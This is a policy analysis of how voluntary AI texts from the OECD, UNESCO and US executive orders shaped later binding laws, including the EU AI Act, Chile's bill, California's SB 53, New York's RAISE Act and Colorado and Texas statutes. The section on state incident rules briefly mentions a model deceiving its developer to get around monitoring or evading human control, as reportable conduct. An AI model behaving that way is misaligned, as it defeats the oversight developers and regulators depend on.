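The Council of Europe's negotiators changed little in the OECD definition of an AI system beyond replacing "can influence" with "may influence". The EU legislators took the phrase on autonomy from the OECD's 2019 version and most of the rest from its 2023 version. They also wrote that a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so software that never changes after release can still count as AI.

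The EU seems to have influenced the OECD too. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed "content" among an AI system's outputs more than two years before the OECD did. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version with "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD says it changed "real" to "physical" partly to align with other international processes. Officials were drafting the voluntary and binding texts at the same time, and many of their governments belonged to both organisations.

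The same wording can still cover different software in different texts. The OECD's blog post gives, as one example of implicit objectives, a driving system with the rule that it must stop at a red light. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a very simple program with such a rule might count as AI for the OECD but not for the EU. The US statute's phrase "in an automated manner" could also exclude models that experts build by hand, which the OECD includes in its explanatory memorandum on the revised definition.

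The definition of AI matters most in the EU, where it helps decide which companies have duties and can face fines. The OECD warns that lawmakers may need further criteria to narrow its broad definition, and the EU does this by setting stricter rules for riskier uses.

US law still uses the OECD's 2019 wording, which the OECD has since replaced. Trump revoked the 2023 order, but Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later, uses the same statutory definition. The OECD could update its text by a decision of its Council, but changing the US definition would require Congress to amend the statute.

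### How much soft law has any enforcement behind it

In 2021, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University published the largest survey of AI soft law. It was a scoping review, which is meant to map a field rather than judge the quality of each item. It covered programmes that dealt with the governance of AI, set expectations that governments could not directly enforce, and appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001 and about 90% from 2017 to 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, their article for the OECD, lists 344 as recommendations or strategies, 158 as sets of principles, and only 16 as certification or voluntary programmes.

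Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30% of the programmes surveyed, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The definition was generous and included employee training, internal committees and checks by an independent third party. The survey recorded only what organisations published, so some may never have used their mechanisms, and others may have had mechanisms they did not publish. It also did not track how many programmes later became law.

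The newer count by Schwab and colleagues covers 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They collected 382 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, as of July 2026, and found 22% of them in binding law. They classed 8% as "comply-or-explain" recommendations, which a body with enforcement powers issues and organisations must either follow or justify ignoring. Most of the provisions are still advice, proposals or strategy. These figures are not comparable with the 30% from 2021, because Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions and left out company principles.

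### Do voluntary texts delay regulation?

Critics argue that voluntary texts give governments an excuse not to legislate and companies an excuse to oppose legislation. A company can cite its ethics principles as proof that the problem is under control, and a minister can announce a code of conduct instead of introducing a difficult bill. Gutierrez and Marchant acknowledge the risk that people will see programmes without enforcement as "ethics washing", a show of concern that changes nothing.

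There is good evidence that companies have wanted this effect. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, reports that organisations often used their internal guidance to argue against hard law. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that in 2019 technology leaders still favoured self-regulation or regulation shared with government. Earlier, video game publishers created a ratings system to keep the government from intervening.

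The games example also supports the other side, because parents got ratings without waiting for a law. Publishers had a reason to make the system work as long as they believed legislators might act. Companies have much less reason to comply with a voluntary scheme once it has removed the threat of legislation.

Defenders reply that soft law is much more than self-regulation. Public bodies created 36% of the programmes in the 2021 survey, and outsiders can sometimes enforce a voluntary standard. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, by one of the survey's authors, gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed agreed standards. Scientists who want an academic career therefore have a strong incentive to comply.

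It is hard to show that voluntary texts delayed a law, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without them. The EU still proposed a binding law less than two years after the OECD's recommendation. The United States endorsed the same recommendation but had no general AI law by January 2025, so political differences probably mattered more than the text. Countries with little soft law do not necessarily legislate quickly either. Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant instrument in each of Chile and Nigeria, a bill still in committee.

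The objection is therefore strongest against principles that companies write for themselves while lobbying against a law, and weaker against texts that governments negotiate, especially when legislators later reuse the wording. Governments can reduce the risk of delay by setting a date for a final decision on whether to make a voluntary text binding. Biden did not set one for the critical infrastructure guidelines.

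## The UNESCO Recommendation in later treaties and national laws

Legislators mostly took their definition of AI from the OECD, but UNESCO's Recommendation could still have influenced their provisions on subjects such as social scoring and human oversight. Such influence is easy to claim because nearly every AI law is newer than the Recommendation and most address some of the same topics.

### Four levels of evidence

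Evidence that the Recommendation influenced a law can be sorted into four levels, from strongest to weakest:

- **Citation:** the law, or an official record of its drafting, cites the Recommendation.
- **Advice:** UNESCO advised on the law or on the policy behind it.
- **Wording:** the law's wording matches the Recommendation's.
- **Timing:** the law merely came later.

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and Viet Nam's National Assembly passed one the next month. Both laws took effect in early 2026, and both countries belong to UNESCO. On those facts alone, the two laws rank only at the lowest level.

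A law can also match the Recommendation without having been influenced by it. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, as paragraph 68 of the Recommendation advises. But the same law denies it to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were probably thinking about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

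Two texts can also match because both borrowed from a third. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (May 2020) and *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2020) both name the OECD's recommendation and the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in their preambles. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had published the guidelines in 2019.

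The adopted Recommendation omits those names. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official account of the negotiations, governments moved the list to an annex of the report because long lists are hard to complete and soon go out of date. Iran wanted to delete the list. The adopted preamble refers to existing frameworks only in general terms, which makes the Recommendation look more original than it was.

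A citation in a treaty or law shows only that the drafters knew of the Recommendation. They may have cited it out of courtesy and taken nothing from it. The strongest evidence of influence would be a citation together with a provision found in no other source, such as the Recommendation's ban on mass surveillance, which allows no exceptions.

### What governments expected the text to do

Some of UNESCO's member states did not want the Recommendation to become a model for law. In the September 2020 draft, ethical standards and international law were to help with "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". Some states objected that nobody had an international mandate to harmonise such norms, and that a variety of rules might allow for improvement. The adopted preamble refers only to "developing AI-related norms". Russia recorded a reservation because it thought even that was premature.

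Governments weakened other passages that a legislature might have copied. The September draft said people would "have the right to be aware" when an algorithm was making a decision. The adopted text says they "should be fully informed", because some states wanted to keep to the rights already listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments also dropped the draft's request that states develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI. At Russia's suggestion, they added that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", although several delegations thought this was already obvious.

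The text's lack of legal force also helped protect some of its stronger language. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation was non-binding and each country's laws would be respected anyway. Delegates used a similar argument against weakening the passage on businesses.

This supports the theory that governments accept more demanding language when it will not bind them. It also means agreement at UNESCO is poor evidence of what the same governments would enact. Japan, for example, accepted the advice against legal personality for AI but asked UNESCO to record that states should not "close the door" on the subject.

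### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has the best-documented link to the Recommendation. The treaty's explanatory report lists the Recommendation among the texts that negotiators took into account (Council of Europe, 2024). UNESCO representatives took part in the negotiations, along with other international organisations and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. The convention therefore meets the test for citation, and also the test for advice if taking part in the negotiations counts as advice.

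It is much harder to identify anything the negotiators took from UNESCO. The Recommendation is one of seven entries on their list, which also includes the OECD's recommendation, the G7's principles for developers of advanced AI, the EU AI Act and three entries for the Council of Europe's own work. The explanatory report is more specific about the OECD, which was the source of the definition of an AI system and inspired the list of stages in a system's life.

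The convention's negotiators did not use UNESCO's account of the AI life cycle, which includes the trade in AI systems, their financing and their disassembly. The convention's explanatory report lists eight stages, from planning and design to retirement, and includes none of these three.

The convention and the Recommendation share many general principles, such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. The OECD and the Council of Europe had endorsed similar principles before 2021, so the overlap does not show which source influenced the convention. The Council of Europe's work may also have influenced the Recommendation, because UNESCO's 2020 drafts mention the Council committee that was then doing preparatory work for the convention.

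The Recommendation's most specific advice is that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI bans neither. Article 16 of the convention requires each state to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to the state. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, which is the usual justification for mass surveillance.

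The convention is not yet in force. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories were 15 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

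The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. In late October, at least four more ratifications were therefore necessary, three of them from member states. The convention must then wait at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027.

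Even then, the convention may change little for companies in the EU. The EU declared when it ratified the convention that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act, which already binds them. The convention could matter more in countries without a general AI law. Norway, for instance, has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies.

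### The UN General Assembly's resolution of March 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it. The resolution mentions the Recommendation among earlier international work, which counts as a citation.

The General Assembly resolution's mention of the Recommendation gives it recognition but no legal force, because resolutions of this kind do not bind states either. The resolution mainly covers safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, and developing countries' access to the technology. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but it does not mention social scoring or address military uses.

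The United States attended the 2021 negotiations at UNESCO only as an observer. Citing the Recommendation created no legal obligations for the US government and may have helped it win support from countries that had negotiated the text.

### Chile, from assessment to bill

Chile is the fullest example of UNESCO's work leading to a draft law. Its government published a national AI policy in October 2021, a month before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. Chile then completed UNESCO's Readiness Assessment.

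In May 2024, Chilean President Gabriel Boric's government updated the country's national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. UNESCO had just assessed Chile and advised its government, so the bill reaches at least the second level of evidence.

The text of the bill leads mainly to Europe. It sorts AI systems into levels of risk, bans those with unacceptable risks, and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, as the EU AI Act does. Its definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2023 wording. The list of principles near the start is even more revealing:

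| EU expert guidelines, 2019 | Chile's bill, 2024 | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human intervention and oversight | Human oversight and determination |
| Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safety and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data protection |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
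| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and equity | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Social and environmental well-being | Sustainability |
| Accountability | Accountability and responsibility | Responsibility and accountability |
| None | Consumer protection | None |
| None | None | Proportionality and do no harm |
| None | None | Awareness and literacy |
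| None | None | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance |

The first seven principles in Chile's bill are those of the EU's expert group, in the same order and nearly the same words. The bill adds consumer protection and leaves out the three UNESCO principles that have no counterpart in the EU guidelines. The word "explainability" could have come from UNESCO, but the OECD uses it too.

UNESCO's assessment may still have affected the decision to legislate, or how quickly the government acted. That kind of influence doesn't show in a bill's wording, and it is hard to separate from Boric's own plans, since Chile was already working on AI policy before the assessment. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, four months after Boric left office, so it is not currently binding.

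### Where the ban on social scoring came from

The Recommendation and the EU AI Act both reject social scoring, and the EU law is the newer of the two. The AI Act became law in 2024, and its ban has applied since February 2025. Someone who compared only the dates of adoption could conclude that the EU had turned UNESCO's advice into law. The drafting history makes that very unlikely:

| Date | Event |
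|---|---|
| April 2019 | The EU's expert group lists the mass scoring of citizens among its main concerns |
| June 2019 | The same group recommends a ban on mass-scale scoring |
| May 2020 | UNESCO's first version does not mention social scoring |
| September 2020 | UNESCO's revised draft does not mention it either |
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, with a ban on social scoring by public authorities |
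| 26–30 April 2021 | Governments begin negotiating UNESCO's text but do not reach paragraph 26 |
| May–June 2021 | Governments propose and discuss changes to paragraph 26 and the rest of the text |
| 25 June 2021 | Governments approve UNESCO's text, now with the sentence on social scoring |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO adopts the Recommendation |

In the September 2020 draft, paragraph 26 ended with the advice that humans should make the final decision in matters of life and death. The version that UNESCO (2021) published after the June meeting also includes the sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance, so that sentence was added between September 2020 and June 2021.

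The date can probably be narrowed further. UNESCO revised the draft in January and February 2021, after 48 member states had sent comments, and circulated the new version in March with its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021). Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, reviewed the latest draft in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published on 30 April. The group quoted the sentence on life-and-death decisions and complained that the sentence covered too few situations. It did not mention social scoring.

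If this paragraph had already ended with a ban on social scoring, a human rights group criticising it would hardly have missed the ban. When Global Partners Digital (2021) returned to the subject in August, it was pleased that the Recommendation "now" mentioned social scoring and mass surveillance, and called this additional language. Governments therefore most likely added the sentence in May or June, a few weeks after the Commission published its proposal.

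The Commission made its proposal before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so the adopted text could not have been a source for it, and neither of UNESCO's 2020 drafts could have supplied the idea. The proposal could plausibly have influenced the Recommendation, however. All EU member states belong to UNESCO, and Spain and Slovenia provided two of the four vice-chairs of the negotiations. Their diplomats would surely have known about the proposal.

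That still falls short of proof. The official account of the negotiations does not identify the government that suggested the sentence. Social scoring was also a familiar worry by 2021, largely because of news coverage of China's social credit system. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead official on the text, said such technologies were invasive and infringed human rights, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. She did not name any country.

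The wording does not show whether UNESCO's negotiators borrowed from the EU. The Commission's proposal covered public authorities that rated people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality, and it applied only if the rating led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated part of life. UNESCO's sentence applies to everyone and does not define its terms, so if the negotiators did borrow, they took the idea without the legal detail.

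The AI Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law, cite the 2019 guidelines of the EU's expert group and summarise the group's seven principles, but they do not mention UNESCO. The Act did grow partly out of soft law, but this was the EU's own. UNESCO's 2020 drafts cite the same guidelines, so both texts probably drew on European work from 2019.

On 29 November 2021, six days after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, Slovenia proposed extending the EU's ban to private companies. At the time, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The final AI Act covers companies, as UNESCO's sentence does. But the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this change in June, before UNESCO's governments approved their text, so timing is the only evidence that UNESCO influenced it.

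The EU's AI Act reflects even less of UNESCO's position on mass surveillance. It contains no general ban on the practice, but it restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

The bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 is also closer to the EU's early wording on social scoring than to UNESCO's. Like the European Commission's 2021 proposal, it has limits similar to these: it bans social scoring only by public authorities, and only when the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate. The bill was still in committee in July 2026.

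### Do governments cite UNESCO and copy Europe?

A sceptic could conclude that governments cite UNESCO because it is respectable but take their rules from the EU or the OECD. Global Partners Digital partly anticipated this view in April 2021, when it predicted that states would refer to the Recommendation in other negotiations even if they never put it into national policy, because it came from a UN agency in which almost every country had a say. The group also thought the Recommendation might influence national policy, since there was no global treaty on AI.

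EU leaders have claimed global influence for the AI Act. When the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. In its 2025 proposal to conclude the convention, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), the Commission described the AI Act as setting a global standard. These statements deserve the same caution as UNESCO's claims about Chile, because both organisations benefit from appearing influential.

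The documents themselves mostly support the sceptic:

| Text | Best evidence of UNESCO's influence | Closest source of the wording examined | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Citation in the explanatory report | OECD, for the definition and life cycle | One ratification, not in force |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Citation | Not traced to one source | Adopted, not binding |
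| Chile's AI bill | Advice, through the assessment | EU and OECD | In committee in July |
| EU AI Act | Timing, for the extension to companies | EU's own earlier work | Law, with the social scoring ban in effect |

None of these texts both cites the Recommendation and contains a provision that can be traced to UNESCO alone. The AI Act, the strongest of these laws, allows large fines but does not mention the Recommendation. The two texts that cite it are a non-binding resolution and a treaty that is not yet in force.

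The sceptic's argument is less convincing about why governments copy the EU's AI Act. Officials who need a bill will look for a text already written like one, and the Act has definitions, duties, regulators and penalties. UNESCO's Recommendation has none of these in a usable form, partly because its member states removed language that resembled law. Officials may therefore copy the Act because they need a legal template, regardless of whose advice persuaded them to act.

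Comparing texts also misses any influence on officials. A ministry that has spent a year answering UNESCO's questions may write a better bill, or realise that it needs one, without copying any of the Recommendation's wording. To detect such influence, researchers would have to interview the drafters or compare countries that completed an assessment with similar countries that did not. Comparing countries would need care, because governments that volunteer for an assessment may already be more interested in regulating AI.

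## The executive order's thresholds and standards in state laws

Executive Order 14110 is easier to trace into later law than the UNESCO Recommendation, because two state laws repeat its main threshold word for word. The order set the threshold for general models at "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill with the final text of the state's RAISE Act. SB 53 does not cite the order, but the identical number and wording are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

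Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by helping to create weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were also the order's three examples of what made a model dangerous. This overlap is weaker evidence of copying than the shared threshold, since many people had the same worries.

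### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, about three months after Biden signed the order. The bill covered models that exceeded this threshold and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

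Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on its work for SB 53. Legislators weakened the new bill as it advanced. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one version would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill.

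Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after his veto, even though it also selects models by size. The two decisions are more consistent than they look, because a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents than in one that makes them liable for failing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Which companies the two laws cover

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad obligations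 "without adequate specificity".

The amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's. They removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also reduced the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

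Both laws now have two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Unlike the 2023 order, which had no revenue test, both laws place most of their duties on large frontier developers.

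The states also require developers to add the computing power they use for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. The Commerce Department's proposed rule had left open whether to count it.

The civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would have to report a serious incident, but neither state could fine it under these provisions for failing to do so.

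### The order and the state laws, line by line

| | 2023 order, section 4.2 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Same, including later training | Same as California |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Planned training | Report to government | No duty | No duty |
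| Computing clusters | Report to government | No duty | No duty |
| Security of model weights | Report to government | Describe in a published framework | Describe in a published framework |
| Safety tests | Report red-team results to government | Publish a summary of risk assessments at release | Same as California |
| Risks from a company's own use of its models | No separate duty | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule |
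| Serious incidents | No duty | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| Maximum civil penalty | None stated in the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Until 20 January 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

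The biggest change is that the state laws require public disclosure, whereas companies answered a confidential government survey under the order. A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

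Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they have written. The leading companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but a state attorney general can now sue a company that breaks its promises. This directly turns soft law into hard law. However, companies still largely decide what their frameworks contain, and cautious lawyers might advise them to promise less.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

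The incident rules have no counterpart in the order. They cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. They also cover the theft of model weights, but only if it results in death or injury.

The order was stricter than the state laws about what happens before a model is released. Neither state requires advance notice of training or keeps a register of large computing clusters. The states regularly receive information about unreleased models only through large developers' confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. Both states also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models, so a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold, falls outside both laws.

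New York imposes more administrative requirements than California. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must identify the company's main owners. Developers will share the office's costs and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York's requirements may become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

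Regulators in California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as their state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but failing to meet them would violate state law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable.

Writing the threshold into a statute protected it from the president but made it harder to update as training methods improve. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend that the legislature change it.

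### NIST's framework as a defence in Colorado and Texas

Colorado and Texas borrowed federal standards instead of the compute threshold. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It required companies that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how AI treats protected groups.

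"Reasonable care" is hard to define in advance, so legislators pointed to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. A company using a high-risk system had to run a risk-management programme, and the framework was one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. If the company met this duty and its others, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The compliance company GLACIS (2026) describes this as a safe harbour. A company that found and fixed a violation itself could also cite compliance with the framework as a defence.

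No company used these protections. Colorado postponed the 2024 act from February to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and does not mention NIST. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, along with the defences.

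The new law gives people rights after a decision goes against them. Suppose a landlord uses software to score applicants and rejects one because of a low score. The landlord must have given notice that it uses the software, and has 30 days after the decision to explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law's requirements for this review are much more precise than UNESCO's advice on human oversight. The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the authority to overrule the software, and must not simply default to its output.

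Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies will usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. The state's budget for the act's first year does not suggest aggressive enforcement. It gives the Department of Law $46,190 for implementation, assuming the department needs 0.4 of an additional employee.

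The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain harmful things, such as encourage suicide or unlawfully discriminate. The attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's *Generative AI Profile* or another recognised framework.

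Texas therefore gave legal weight to the companion profile that NIST wrote under the 2023 order, whereas Colorado had relied on the older general framework. But the Texas defence is narrow in practice, since a company that intended to discriminate is unlikely to have followed NIST's advice carefully. The defence also depends on the current version of the profile, so federal officials could change what Texas companies must do to qualify.

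### Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to limit state AI laws. The order argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups (Federal Register, 2025). It also claims that states are forcing "ideological bias" into models, and cites Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example.

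Trump's order could not cancel any state law. Under Article VI of the US Constitution, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. Executive orders are not included, and no statute lets the president set aside state AI laws. Trump effectively acknowledged this by asking his advisers to draft legislation that would override those laws. In the meantime, he told federal officials to put pressure on the states in other ways.

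The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. One suggested argument is that states unconstitutionally regulate business beyond their borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Another argument is that some reporting requirements compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. This is probably a greater threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both consist largely of disclosure requirements.

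The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list were to lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. Congress controls federal spending and its conditions, so the order faces the same problem that defeated Trump's withholding of grants from sanctuary cities.

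Trump also gave tasks to the heads of two independent agencies, which Biden had only encouraged to act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Agencies can override state law only within the powers Congress has given them. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to block all state net neutrality laws, partly because the agency had just said it had no authority of its own to regulate the subject.

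Trump's order has had its most visible success so far in Colorado, although no court gave a final judgment against the state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement law 17 days later. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure for a new law, but a working group had already proposed the text in March. Polis had created the group in October 2025, before Trump's order, and the legislature adopted its text nearly unchanged. xAI's lawsuit was still pending in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new law too.

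The administration continued to use the repealed act as an example. Its July proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 20 August that a judge was still considering whether to block that law.

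Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, making it the first major state AI law to pass in defiance of the order, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

### Pre-emption bills in Congress

Unlike the president, Congress can pre-empt (displace) state law by passing a valid statute, and SB 53 provides that it will not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Republicans tried again to pre-empt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and Trump issued his order after that attempt also failed.

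The 2026 proposals offered more federal regulation in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

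Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. California had abandoned even annual audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

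A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state the power to block unsafe models. Senate negotiators were still working on the text in mid-September, so it had not displaced any state law.

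### Do state laws fill a gap or create a patchwork?

Supporters of state laws say someone had to act after Trump revoked the 2023 order and Congress failed to replace it. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York copied most of it. The leading developers sell nationwide, so people in other states can also read the documents that California requires.

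Opponents argue that each new law adds lawyers' fees, paperwork and legal risk. Many technology companies warned that Colorado's 2024 act would drive businesses away from the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. A bank or employer operating in 20 states could face 20 definitions of an important decision, each with its own notices and appeal procedures. Small companies would find this hardest because they have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

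The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is much stronger for laws like Colorado's than for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Colorado regulates ordinary businesses that use AI, while the other two laws put most of their duties on a handful of companies with revenues above $500 million. Those companies can write one framework for both states, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will normally meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden would grow if New York added different requirements through rulemaking, or if other states chose new thresholds.

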